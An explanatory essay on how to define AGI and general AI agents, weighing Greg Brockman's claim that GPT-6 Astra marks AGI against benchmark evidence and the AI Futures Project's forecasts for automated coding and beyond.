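# When AI agents will handle most general tasks, and whether a lab will claim AGI before then

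## What counts as a general agent, and what counts as claiming AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or beats people across most cognitive work. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). OpenAI has since declared AGI its goal. It is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, along with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs increasingly sell agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or office software.

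People who follow the field disagree about when agents will be able to do most of the tasks that people do, and about whether a leading lab will say it has AGI before it has such an agent. Both disagreements are partly about definitions. Musser (2026) points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

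### What an agent does

An agent runs in a loop, whereas a simple chatbot answers and stops. The agent's model takes in the goal and whatever is on the screen, plans a next step, carries it out with a tool, checks the result, and plans again, until it marks the job done or hands it back to a person.

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to update the customer database from a folder of forty signed contracts and to put every renewal date in the team's calendar. The agent opens a contract, reads the name, price and term, and searches the database, where it finds two customers with nearly the same name. It compares addresses, picks one, fills in the form, saves it, and reloads the page to check that the entry was saved. One contract has no end date, so a good agent sets it aside and asks. If the agent makes up a date instead, the manager finds out a year later. Each step is easy, but getting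 all forty contracts right is hard. If each contract comes out right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is 0.98 to the fortieth power, or about 45%, which is why the agent checks its entries to improve those odds.

OpenAI advertised roughly this kind of work when it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* lists online forms, customer records and calendars among the things it can handle. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the bottleneck had been people writing connectors between programs, and that an agent good enough at using a computer can do without those connectors. An agent that works through the screen can be more general because it can in principle reach any program a clerk can. A *general agent*, then, is one that can do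 most of the tasks people do at a computer, to a standard an employer would accept.

### The competing definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is a demanding definition, because the system must work largely alone and do better than people, not just equal them, at most of the work people are paid for. Read literally, that work includes nursing and plumbing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses a much looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention autonomy or economically valuable work and doesn't indicate how to measure whether a system qualifies.

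Google DeepMind's researchers drew a grid instead of a line. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rate a system on performance and on generality separately. Generality has two values, narrow and general. Performance has five levels above "no AI":

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
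| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A general system is rated by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled person on most of them. The comparison group depends on the task. For English writing, it includes only people fluent in English. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best fits many earlier ideas of AGI, but they match OpenAI's Charter definition to "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI", the lowest AGI level.

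A pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, shows why performance and breadth should be assessed separately. Musser notes that the first large language models were the reverse, barely articulate but general, and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas holds that this generality made them AGI. Morris and colleagues disagree, because a model that will attempt anything but is not reliably correct has breadth without enough performance. Their own treatment of breadth has also drawn criticism. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer a scale of generality to a yes-or-no property. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, describes their five levels, which rise with the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. Such a scale is more useful for forecasting, since few people expect agents to go from narrow to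 general all at once.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score an AI on ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and AGI requires 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A model that cannot retain what it learns can score at most 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude physical skills and specialized economic know-how, and they do not offer the score as a predictor of automation.

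Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, though a different ten, and compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. They report a profile across the faculties and set no pass mark. Scoring above the sample's median on all ten is a lower bar than the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues, because the median adult is much worse at accounting, for example, than the median accountant.

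The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, needed events that one could put a date on. Its main milestones, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) sets them out, are these:

- *Automated Coder*: the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers need not be useless by then. The company only has to prefer AI without engineers to engineers without AI.
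- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI): an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When the group writes "AGI" in its forecasts, it means this.

The *Superhuman AI Researcher* falls in between. In November 2026, the group described it as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.

### What the definitions leave open

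Almost all of these definitions use "most" or a similar word, but an agent's share of the work depends on whether you count tasks, hours or wages. Suppose an office has ten kinds of task each week. Seven take two hours each, and the other three take 26 hours in total. An agent that can do the seven short ones does 70% of the tasks but 35% of the hours. If the people who do the long tasks also earn twice as much per hour, the agent's share of the wage bill is 14 out of 66, or about 21%. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable" suggests counting wages but doesn't settle the question. Morris and colleagues explicitly decline to set a percentage, though they expect the necessary share of tasks to be very high and probably short of 100%.

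Whether physical work counts changes the answer just as much. If 40% of paid work is physical, an agent that does 70% of the rest covers only 42% of the total, which is not most of it. OpenAI's Charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, since the company had closed its robotics division in 2021, and they leave physical tasks out of their own grid.

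Definitions also differ on whom the machine has to beat. The candidates so far range from the median adult with a secondary education to the best expert alive, and AI could reach those two standards years apart. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls these choices hidden parameters (which humans, which tasks, under what conditions) and argues that they largely determine whether a system counts as AGI. The example of the seven short tasks suggests this is right.

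These definitions rarely mention cost, which is odd because people use the concept to predict what will happen to jobs. An agent that cost $500 for an hour's bookkeeping could pass every test of Morris and of Hendrycks, but no firm would use it. The Automated Coder milestone includes cost indirectly, because a company making that choice would consider it. A long-running survey of AI experts includes it explicitly. Aguilera Briones quotes the survey's milestone as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

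"Unaided" also determines how much supervision is allowed, and the labs' definitions differ on this. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous". Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately, with six levels from "no AI" to "AI as an agent", and stress that people deploying a capable system may reasonably choose to limit its autonomy. So a system whose work is approved by a person could be AGI by Google DeepMind's definition but not by OpenAI's.

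### One agent, several verdicts

Suppose the agent from the ten-task office can do 70% of the kinds of computer task about as well as the median skilled employee. A person checks on it a few times a day and approves anything irreversible. It cannot do long work that requires remembering for weeks what it has learned on the job.

| Definition | Does the agent meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General agent | By number of tasks, yes | By hours or wages, no |
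| OpenAI's Charter | No | It equals people and does not outperform them; someone supervises it |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | Nobody can tell | There is no measure |
| Emerging AGI | Yes | It is well above unskilled level on most tasks |
| Competent AGI | Arguable | 70% is "most", but hardly a "very high" share |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Weak long-term memory keeps it below 100% |
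| Automated Coder | Depends | Long software projects may be among its failures |
| TED-AI | No | It is at the median, and 30% of tasks are missing |

An agent like this would change office life a good deal, but it clearly meets only the weakest of the published definitions of AGI. Aguilera Briones similarly applied several definitions to a real argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, a performance-based definition supported the claim, while the psychological definition, the skill-learning definition and the Levels grid did not. The economic definition could not be applied without data on machines replacing labor. One person did all the scoring, so the individual results should be treated with some caution, but they clearly differ across definitions.

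### Capability, wide use and announcement

An agent becoming able to do most computer work, most offices using such an agent, and a company announcing AGI are separate events that may not happen in that order.

For Morris and colleagues, a system qualifies as AGI once it demonstrably can do the tasks, even if law, custom or safety keeps it off the market. It can be hard for outsiders to tell when that happens, because labs hold models back. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the solution came from an internal model more capable than the one OpenAI had just released.

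Wide use comes later than capability and depends on other things. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, "Expert" in principle but perhaps only "Competent" in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that got the best out of it. Changing a whole economy takes more, since the technology has to keep improving, spread to most industries and set off further inventions. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* observes that generality alone does not guarantee this. Steady employment figures therefore do not prove that general agents do not exist, because they are evidence about use rather than capability.

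### Four grades of claim

An announcement can come at any time, since it needs only a speaker. How much it commits the speaker to varies a lot.

A *formal declaration* is a company's official statement that it has reached AGI. For a while, a declaration by OpenAI would have had legal consequences, because its contracts with Microsoft made some of Microsoft's rights depend on AGI (an earlier version reportedly defined it by about $100 billion in profits). The October 2025 terms would have required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This was the only arrangement under which OpenAI's claim would have needed outside confirmation. New terms in April 2026 made the payments independent of technical progress, which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause.

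An *executive's opinion* commits only the executive. Brockman gave one at the Astra launch when he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and he left users to decide whether the model qualifies (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). His closing line, "Welcome to the AGI era", is a *slogan*, which one cannot really test. An unpublished *private belief* inside a lab may be the best informed of all, but outsiders learn of it only through leaks, testimony or resignations.

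Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said much the same as Brockman that month. The AGI Society complains that neither man named a definition or a test, and adds that no generally accepted test exists. A forecast that "a lab will claim AGI early" therefore means little until the forecaster says which grade of claim would count.

### How to read a forecast

Forecasters usually report a median: the date they think is as likely to be too early as too late. It is a convenient number, and it leaves out most of what they believe. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

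| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts are about two years apart, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. Citing only Lifland's median of 2030 would hide his uncertainty, since he gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of no arrival before October 2070.

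The lopsided shape is normal because the event cannot happen in the past, which leaves little room on the early side, while delay has no limit. A second reason, which one of the forecasters gave to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that computing power and research staff are projected to grow more slowly in later years, so the same amount of progress takes longer.

These dates also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or a new law would delay the real date without making the forecast wrong. Some forecasts instead give a probability by a fixed date. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A 35% chance puts the median after the end of 2027 and a 65% chance puts it before, so the range covers people who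 would give quite different dates.

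## The view that general agents are already here

Some people in the industry think that what the forecasters predict has already happened. The best known is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who has access to models that outside forecasters cannot see.

### What Brockman said at the Astra launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman presented it to reporters in a closed briefing the same day. He said that, in his personal opinion, "we're there". Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes him as expecting that people will one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and possibly to this model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he had once expected a single big moment, but now thought AGI had come in pieces and that it was "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI.

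Greg Brockman did not define AGI when he said it had arrived, so reporters chose which definition to use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quoted OpenAI's loose phrase "generally smarter than humans" alongside his remark. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the much stricter wording of OpenAI's Charter.

Someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes this account from Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Android Authority reported that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, and the company's launch post doesn't call it that either. Some coverage suggested otherwise. Franzen wrote that the company itself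 says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI.

The point about the contract was accurate, but it had only recently become so. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, counts 129 days between the new Microsoft terms and the briefing. Willison records that in late February OpenAI was still affirming that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. The same remark that month could have started a legal argument.

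### Earlier claims, and the missing fifth

OpenAI's leaders had been making such statements for some time, rarely with a definition. In January 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, as Goldman (2025) recalls in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. In an interview published that month, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that, for each of the five levels on OpenAI's internal scale, one could find people who would call it AGI. PYMNTS, in *Sam Altman* (2025), reported this under the headline that OpenAI's new model had passed the "AGI Threshold".

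By August 2025, Altman was saying that the term "AGI" was not useful, according to Goldman. Some time after OpenAI's October 2025 deal with Microsoft, he suggested on a podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central.

His last comments on AGI before the Astra launch were in a podcast episode that Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September 2026. Information Age quotes him calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and saying that declaring it would have no significance. In the same interview he said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". He and Brockman therefore disagreed less than the headlines suggest, since both thought current models were at or near AGI. They differed on whether it was worth saying so. Huang's endorsement came four days after the launch, and his company, Nvidia, is a major partner of OpenAI.

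These statements are weak evidence about what the models can do. Altman's position, for one, moved back and forth while the models only improved.

An earlier remark by Brockman is more informative because he gave a reason for it. *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, a news item from the coverage of Elon Musk's legal fight with Altman over OpenAI, quotes him as saying that the models were "smart and capable" but "not fully connected to the world", and that society was still working out how to integrate them. On this account, the remaining 20 percent was mostly access, and little of it, if any, was intelligence.

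### The argument from computer use

If agents were missing access, one that can use a computer as people do should have most of it. Brockman argues roughly this in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch. He also complains that connectors expose only some of a program's functions, and that many programs offer nothing to connect to. OpenAI's founders had wanted to train such an agent since November 2015. Brockman says that with Astra, computer use has "really crossed the threshold for me".

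Much office work consists of operating software. If an agent can operate nearly all software and is clever enough to know what to do with it, it can do most office work, which makes it a general agent. These two conditions need separate evidence. A demonstration in which Astra formats a contract and books a tennis court is some evidence that an agent can operate nearly all software. Showing that it is clever enough requires results on difficult jobs, including a count of the failures.

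Brockman also has an answer to people who say that AI still lacks some faculty. He told Stratechery that OpenAI once imagined a moment everyone would recognize as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". If AGI arrives one ability at a time, a critic who waits for the last ability will be waiting for a system far better than a person, because the earlier abilities will be superhuman by then, as Astra's mathematical ability arguably is already.

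The ability critics mention most is lasting memory. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after training. Brockman said he cares whether the system learns from its user and adapts, and called the mechanism a detail, whether that means changing its internal weights or writing notes in a scratchpad. He said scratchpads had gone "unreasonably far", whereas two years earlier people had thought models would need to process very long texts all at once.

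Astra can keep running notes during a long session and search the earlier parts of it. Earlier models working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, filled their context window in long sessions and compressed their work into a summary, which could drop details such as why a fix had failed.

### Astra's launch results

The numbers behind the claim come from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. Here are some of them, beside the scores of OpenAI's previous best model and the highest score OpenAI lists for any Anthropic Claude model.

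| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer, partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam (using a computer) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench (professional work) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | 99.9% | 7.8% | 30.2% |
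| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra's most impressive results are in mathematics. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The model also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes by changing a term that had stood for more than 80 years. Few people alive could do either, but the claim that general agents are already here is about most fields, not only mathematics.

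Brockman's argument depends most on computer use, where Astra's gains are smaller. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld, compared with 75 for its predecessor. Its score of 72.6% includes credit for partly finished tasks, so it may have completed fewer than 72.6% of them. With this kind of scoring, an agent that got three quarters of the way through every expense claim would score 75% without completing any. On AutomationBench, Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score but reached only 41.4%.

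The last two rows of the table count against calling Astra the first AGI. It scored 0.3 points higher than OpenAI's previous model on the composite index, and three Claude models beat it both there and on Humanity's Last Exam. If Astra counts as AGI, it is hard to see why Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't. These results fit Altman's view that the threshold passed unnoticed better than Brockman's view that one model was the first to cross it.

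### What the ARC-AGI-3 score means

The exception is ARC-AGI-3, where no other model in the table came close. It is also the result most relevant to generality, because it tests learning. The ARC Prize Foundation gives a player small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves, and then reach the goal.

ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that about 500 members of the public played the games, and that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. This baseline is harder to beat than the typical person's performance because it excludes people who failed the level. Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It kept notes in a compact algebraic shorthand, recording where things were and the required order of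 moves. ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, but it now reports that Astra has reached human parity on this measure.

These results depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. A second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness, which also produced the efficiency figures. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and by that criterion Astra isn't an AGI.

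OpenAI replies that its settings are closer to real use and do not target this test. That is reasonable, since a person playing a game doesn't lose their train of thought every few moves. But the score then measures a model plus its software, and by that standard Astra was not the first to reach it. According to TechRepublic, Nvidia had reached 100% on the public set of games in August by giving Claude Opus 5 elaborate memory and tools, although that model scores only about 30% by itself.

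The cost of the 99.9% run, about $18,800, is another qualification. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but declines to call it AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games are closed, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs.

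### Objections and replies

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but "all" is a higher bar than most definitions set. A system could fail at some things a child finds easy and still do most of what people do at a computer. An employer can ignore failures that are confined to odd puzzles, but if the agent can't tell apart two customers with similar names, somebody has to check every record, and the agent saves much less work than its mathematical ability would suggest.

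Walsh also says that ARC-AGI-3 measures only fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, and that there may never be a single test of generality. This is harder to answer, because the defenders' best reply is to cite the full set of results, which is mixed.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticizes definitions of AGI for the vagueness that Aguilera Briones describes, and also because what counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. Strictly, that argument counts against a confident no as much as a confident yes. Her narrower complaint that people have moved much too quickly from scores on particular tests to talk of a new era is stronger.

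Siegler objects that nothing will change overnight, and asks why, if AGI is here, his computer still can't get his mother home from the airport. The first point concerns only how widely the model is used, which OpenAI itself restricted. It released Astra to a limited set of organizations first, and businesses can't use the model until an administrator turns it on. The airport question is a better objection because it concerns capability. Rebooking a stranded traveler means dealing with an airline's website, a changing situation and perhaps a telephone queue, and one mistake can make the whole task go badly wrong. Axios likewise noted that it remained to be seen whether Astra could do such advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

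### Astra against OpenAI's Charter

The Charter's definition has several parts, and Astra does better on some than on others.

*Highly autonomous.* Astra carries out long sequences of steps alone. According to OpenAI, it fills in routine gaps, keeps working while it waits for an answer, and holds off on consequential decisions until the user replies. OpenAI's monitors can also stop it, though these limits may reflect OpenAI's caution more than Astra's abilities. On OpenAI's internal safety benchmark for computer use, where lower is better, Astra scored 2.4% against 22.0% for its predecessor, so it probably needs less supervision. But the OSWorld tasks took about 40 minutes each, so they provide little evidence of how Astra would handle a job that runs for weeks. Astra meets this criterion for short work, but the launch results don't settle whether it does for long work.

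Astra outperforms humans in parts of mathematics and in the ARC games. The other results in the tables compare it with other models, so its better performance than GPT-5.6 Sol on spreadsheets doesn't establish that it outperforms an accountant.

OpenAI measures performance on economically valuable work with a benchmark called GDPval, but TechRepublic noted that it was absent from the launch materials. The omission doesn't mean Astra scored badly, but GDPval would be the most important evidence for a claim that Astra can do "most economically valuable work", as the Charter requires. The nearest substitutes are OpenAI's internal design tasks, where Astra scored 50.0%, and its internal data-science tasks, where it scored 40.9%. Neither score amounts to "most". Astra also does no physical work, which matters if the Charter's definition includes it.

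The launch results do not show that Astra meets the Charter's definition. But they do not rule out that it meets the definition for computer work alone, because a system that handles most ordinary tasks can still score low on a test of hard ones.

### Astra against the psychological definition

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does not consider how much an ability is worth to an employer. The launch results are relevant to several of the ten abilities in that definition, though OpenAI did not design its tests to measure them.

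| Ability | Evidence | Does Astra have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | New results on prime gaps | Yes |
| Reading and writing | GPT-5 already had full marks | Very probably |
| Reasoning about new problems | 99.9% or 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Probably |
| Working memory | 96.3% at retrieving items from very long texts | Probably |
| Visual processing | 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a screen | For screens, yes |
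| Speed | Often faster than people at forms and web pages, by Brockman's account | Probably |
| Storing new long-term memories | Written notes and searchable sessions | Disputed |

The last row alone could decide the matter. If Astra's notes don't count as memory, it can't score above 90%, the same limit as GPT-5, however much its mathematics improves. If they do count, as Brockman's argument implies, the largest known gap has at least begun to close.

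Suppose Astra spends a year in a company's accounts department. A new human employee would learn which supplier always sends the wrong invoice, and Astra could do the same by writing a note and checking it when needed. The employee would also get quicker at spotting entries that look wrong, without being able to explain how, and it is much less clear that this kind of skill can be written down. An employer could test for improvement by comparing Astra's twelfth month-end close with its first.

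## The view that they arrive within about three years

Brockman's case rests on models that people can already use. Other forecasters think those models are not yet general agents but expect AI to reach that point by about the end of 2029, because labs are giving AI more and more of the work of building better AI. The AI Futures Project has made the most explicit forecast of this kind. Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo produce its dates. The group has put its model online with adjustable inputs, so readers can see how different assumptions change the date.

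The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) into three stages. AI first takes over a lab's coding, then learns to judge which experiments to run, and finally improves itself without human help until it reaches TED-AI. TED-AI is the model's closest equivalent to a general agent, but it requires considerably more capability. So if the model's date for TED-AI is right, general agents should exist by then and could exist well before.

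This forecast about office work begins with programmers because much of AI research is programming, labs can use a new coding model the day it works, and a lab that works faster should produce better models of every kind. The last of these claims is the disputed one.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The model is based on *effective compute*, which combines the computing power a lab uses in training with improvements in its methods. A lab that learns to train an equally capable AI with half the computing power has doubled its effective compute. The group projects how fast this quantity will grow and estimates how much of it an Automated Coder needs. Nobody knows that amount, so the forecasters extend a trend they can observe today to a level that seems right for the milestone.

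In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project favors extrapolating *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers at the leading labs work with AI than without it. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means that AI adds nothing. For the Automated Coder, it uses an uplift of about 20x, marked down from the full model's median of 32x.

Revenue is easier to observe. The leading developer's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow, so they put its current rate at five to seven times a year. It is hard to choose the level of revenue that corresponds to the milestone. Suppose a lab earns $50 billion a year and its revenue grows sixfold annually. An Automated Coder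 would arrive in 20 months if it corresponds to annual revenue of $1 trillion, or in 31 months if it corresponds to $5 trillion. Revenue can also rise for reasons unrelated to capability, such as when a company moves chips from research to serving customers.

The group's original method used the *time horizon* measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model can complete with a given probability. It is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he requires, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

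The shape of the curve matters far more. The forecasters think each doubling may come faster than the last, since an AI that beats people at every length of task would have an infinite time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that the input controlling the bend could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and that time horizon is probably too poorly defined for anyone to settle the question. METR's model puts nearly complete automation of AI research in about 2032, a few years later than Kokotajlo does.

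Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the model mixes the results. Uplift gets the most weight because the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is clearer for it than for the other two, and its growth looks closer to a plain exponential than that of time horizons. Time horizon is easier to measure, while revenue is the least direct guide to coding ability.

The methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. The agreement is some evidence for those dates, but weaker than agreement among three independent estimates, because all three methods rely on the same projection of effective compute and each forecaster chose the inputs for all three. The group also concedes that it may have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its views, and that Lifland had seen the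 simple uplift results before he set his uplift inputs.

### The uplift method by hand

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that the Automated Coder would require an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in spring 2028.

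People disagree about the present uplift, so it is worth running the sum again with other figures.

| Present uplift | Uplift minus 1 | Doublings to reach 19 | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 0.04 | 8.9 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | 0.2 | 6.6 | 33 | Spring 2029 |
| 2x | 1 | 4.25 | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| 4x | 3 | 2.7 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |

The two low figures are the ends of a range from a METR study, which METR thinks understates the effect. The 4x comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff. The benefit from AI differs by a factor of 75 between the first row and the last, yet the dates are only about two and a half years apart. With exponential growth, a large error about where things stand today shifts the date by only a few doubling times.

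An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date much more than an error in the requirement does. Kokotajlo's 2x gives early 2030 with a doubling time of ten months and November 2027 with one of 3.5 months. Raising the requirement from 20x to 32x adds less than four months.

The evidence for the doubling time is weak. Reported uplift among Anthropic's staff rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which would mean the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. The group lengthens this to 3.5 months because the model behind the later figure, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it to five, partly in deference to colleagues who sense slower growth. Staff may well exaggerate the gain, but that wouldn't change the doubling time if they always exaggerated by the same factor. A more worrying problem is that the two surveys used different measures.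 The earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the apparent growth could come from the change of method.

In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was November 2027, about six months earlier than a hand calculation from his inputs gives. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI masters more kinds of coding task, which probably explains most of the difference.

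### From coding to general ability

An Automated Coder would speed up a lab's research less than its coding. Suppose half the time on a project goes into writing code and the other half into waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. Even instant coding would then only double the lab's speed. To go faster, the lab has to learn more from each experiment, which takes *research taste*, the group's term for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

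The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives when AI has the research taste of the best human researcher as well as the coding skill. How soon that happens depends on how much taste AI already has when it takes over coding, and on how quickly it gains more. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 equaled expert humans at research taste. These results support a short gap between the two milestones, but the tasks were verifiable, and taste may be easiest to learn where a model can check its guesses.

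From then on AI improves itself, and progress either speeds up or slows down. New ideas get harder to find, but AI with better taste finds them more efficiently. If the improvement in taste outweighs the added difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the last, five doublings take about 3.4 years. They take 8.2 years if each takes 25% longer than the last. The model's simulations include both cases. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 60% chance that AI would go from Automated Coder to superintelligence, which is well beyond TED-AI, within three years. The model gave 43% with his inputs, and he raised it mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

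All of this concerns AI research. The remaining step, from the best AI researcher to the best accountant, lawyer and sales manager, has the least support. The AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough".

Once AI can do first-rate AI research, the argument goes, a lab could set an unlimited number of AI researchers to work on any weakness that remained. If its models were bad at tax advice, for example, the AI researchers would design better training for it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes this view in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), where he expects AI that can do all white-collar work to follow soon after a superhuman AI researcher.

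The economist Karthik Tadepalli thinks this assumes what is in dispute. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he points out that many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research but expect a lack of data to stall progress elsewhere. An AI researcher can test a new training method overnight. But learning whether a negotiator should have held out for a better price requires records of real negotiations and their outcomes, and more research talent wouldn't produce those records any faster. On this view, evidence that labs are speeding up doesn't bear on the last step at all. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but adds that he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to take a side.

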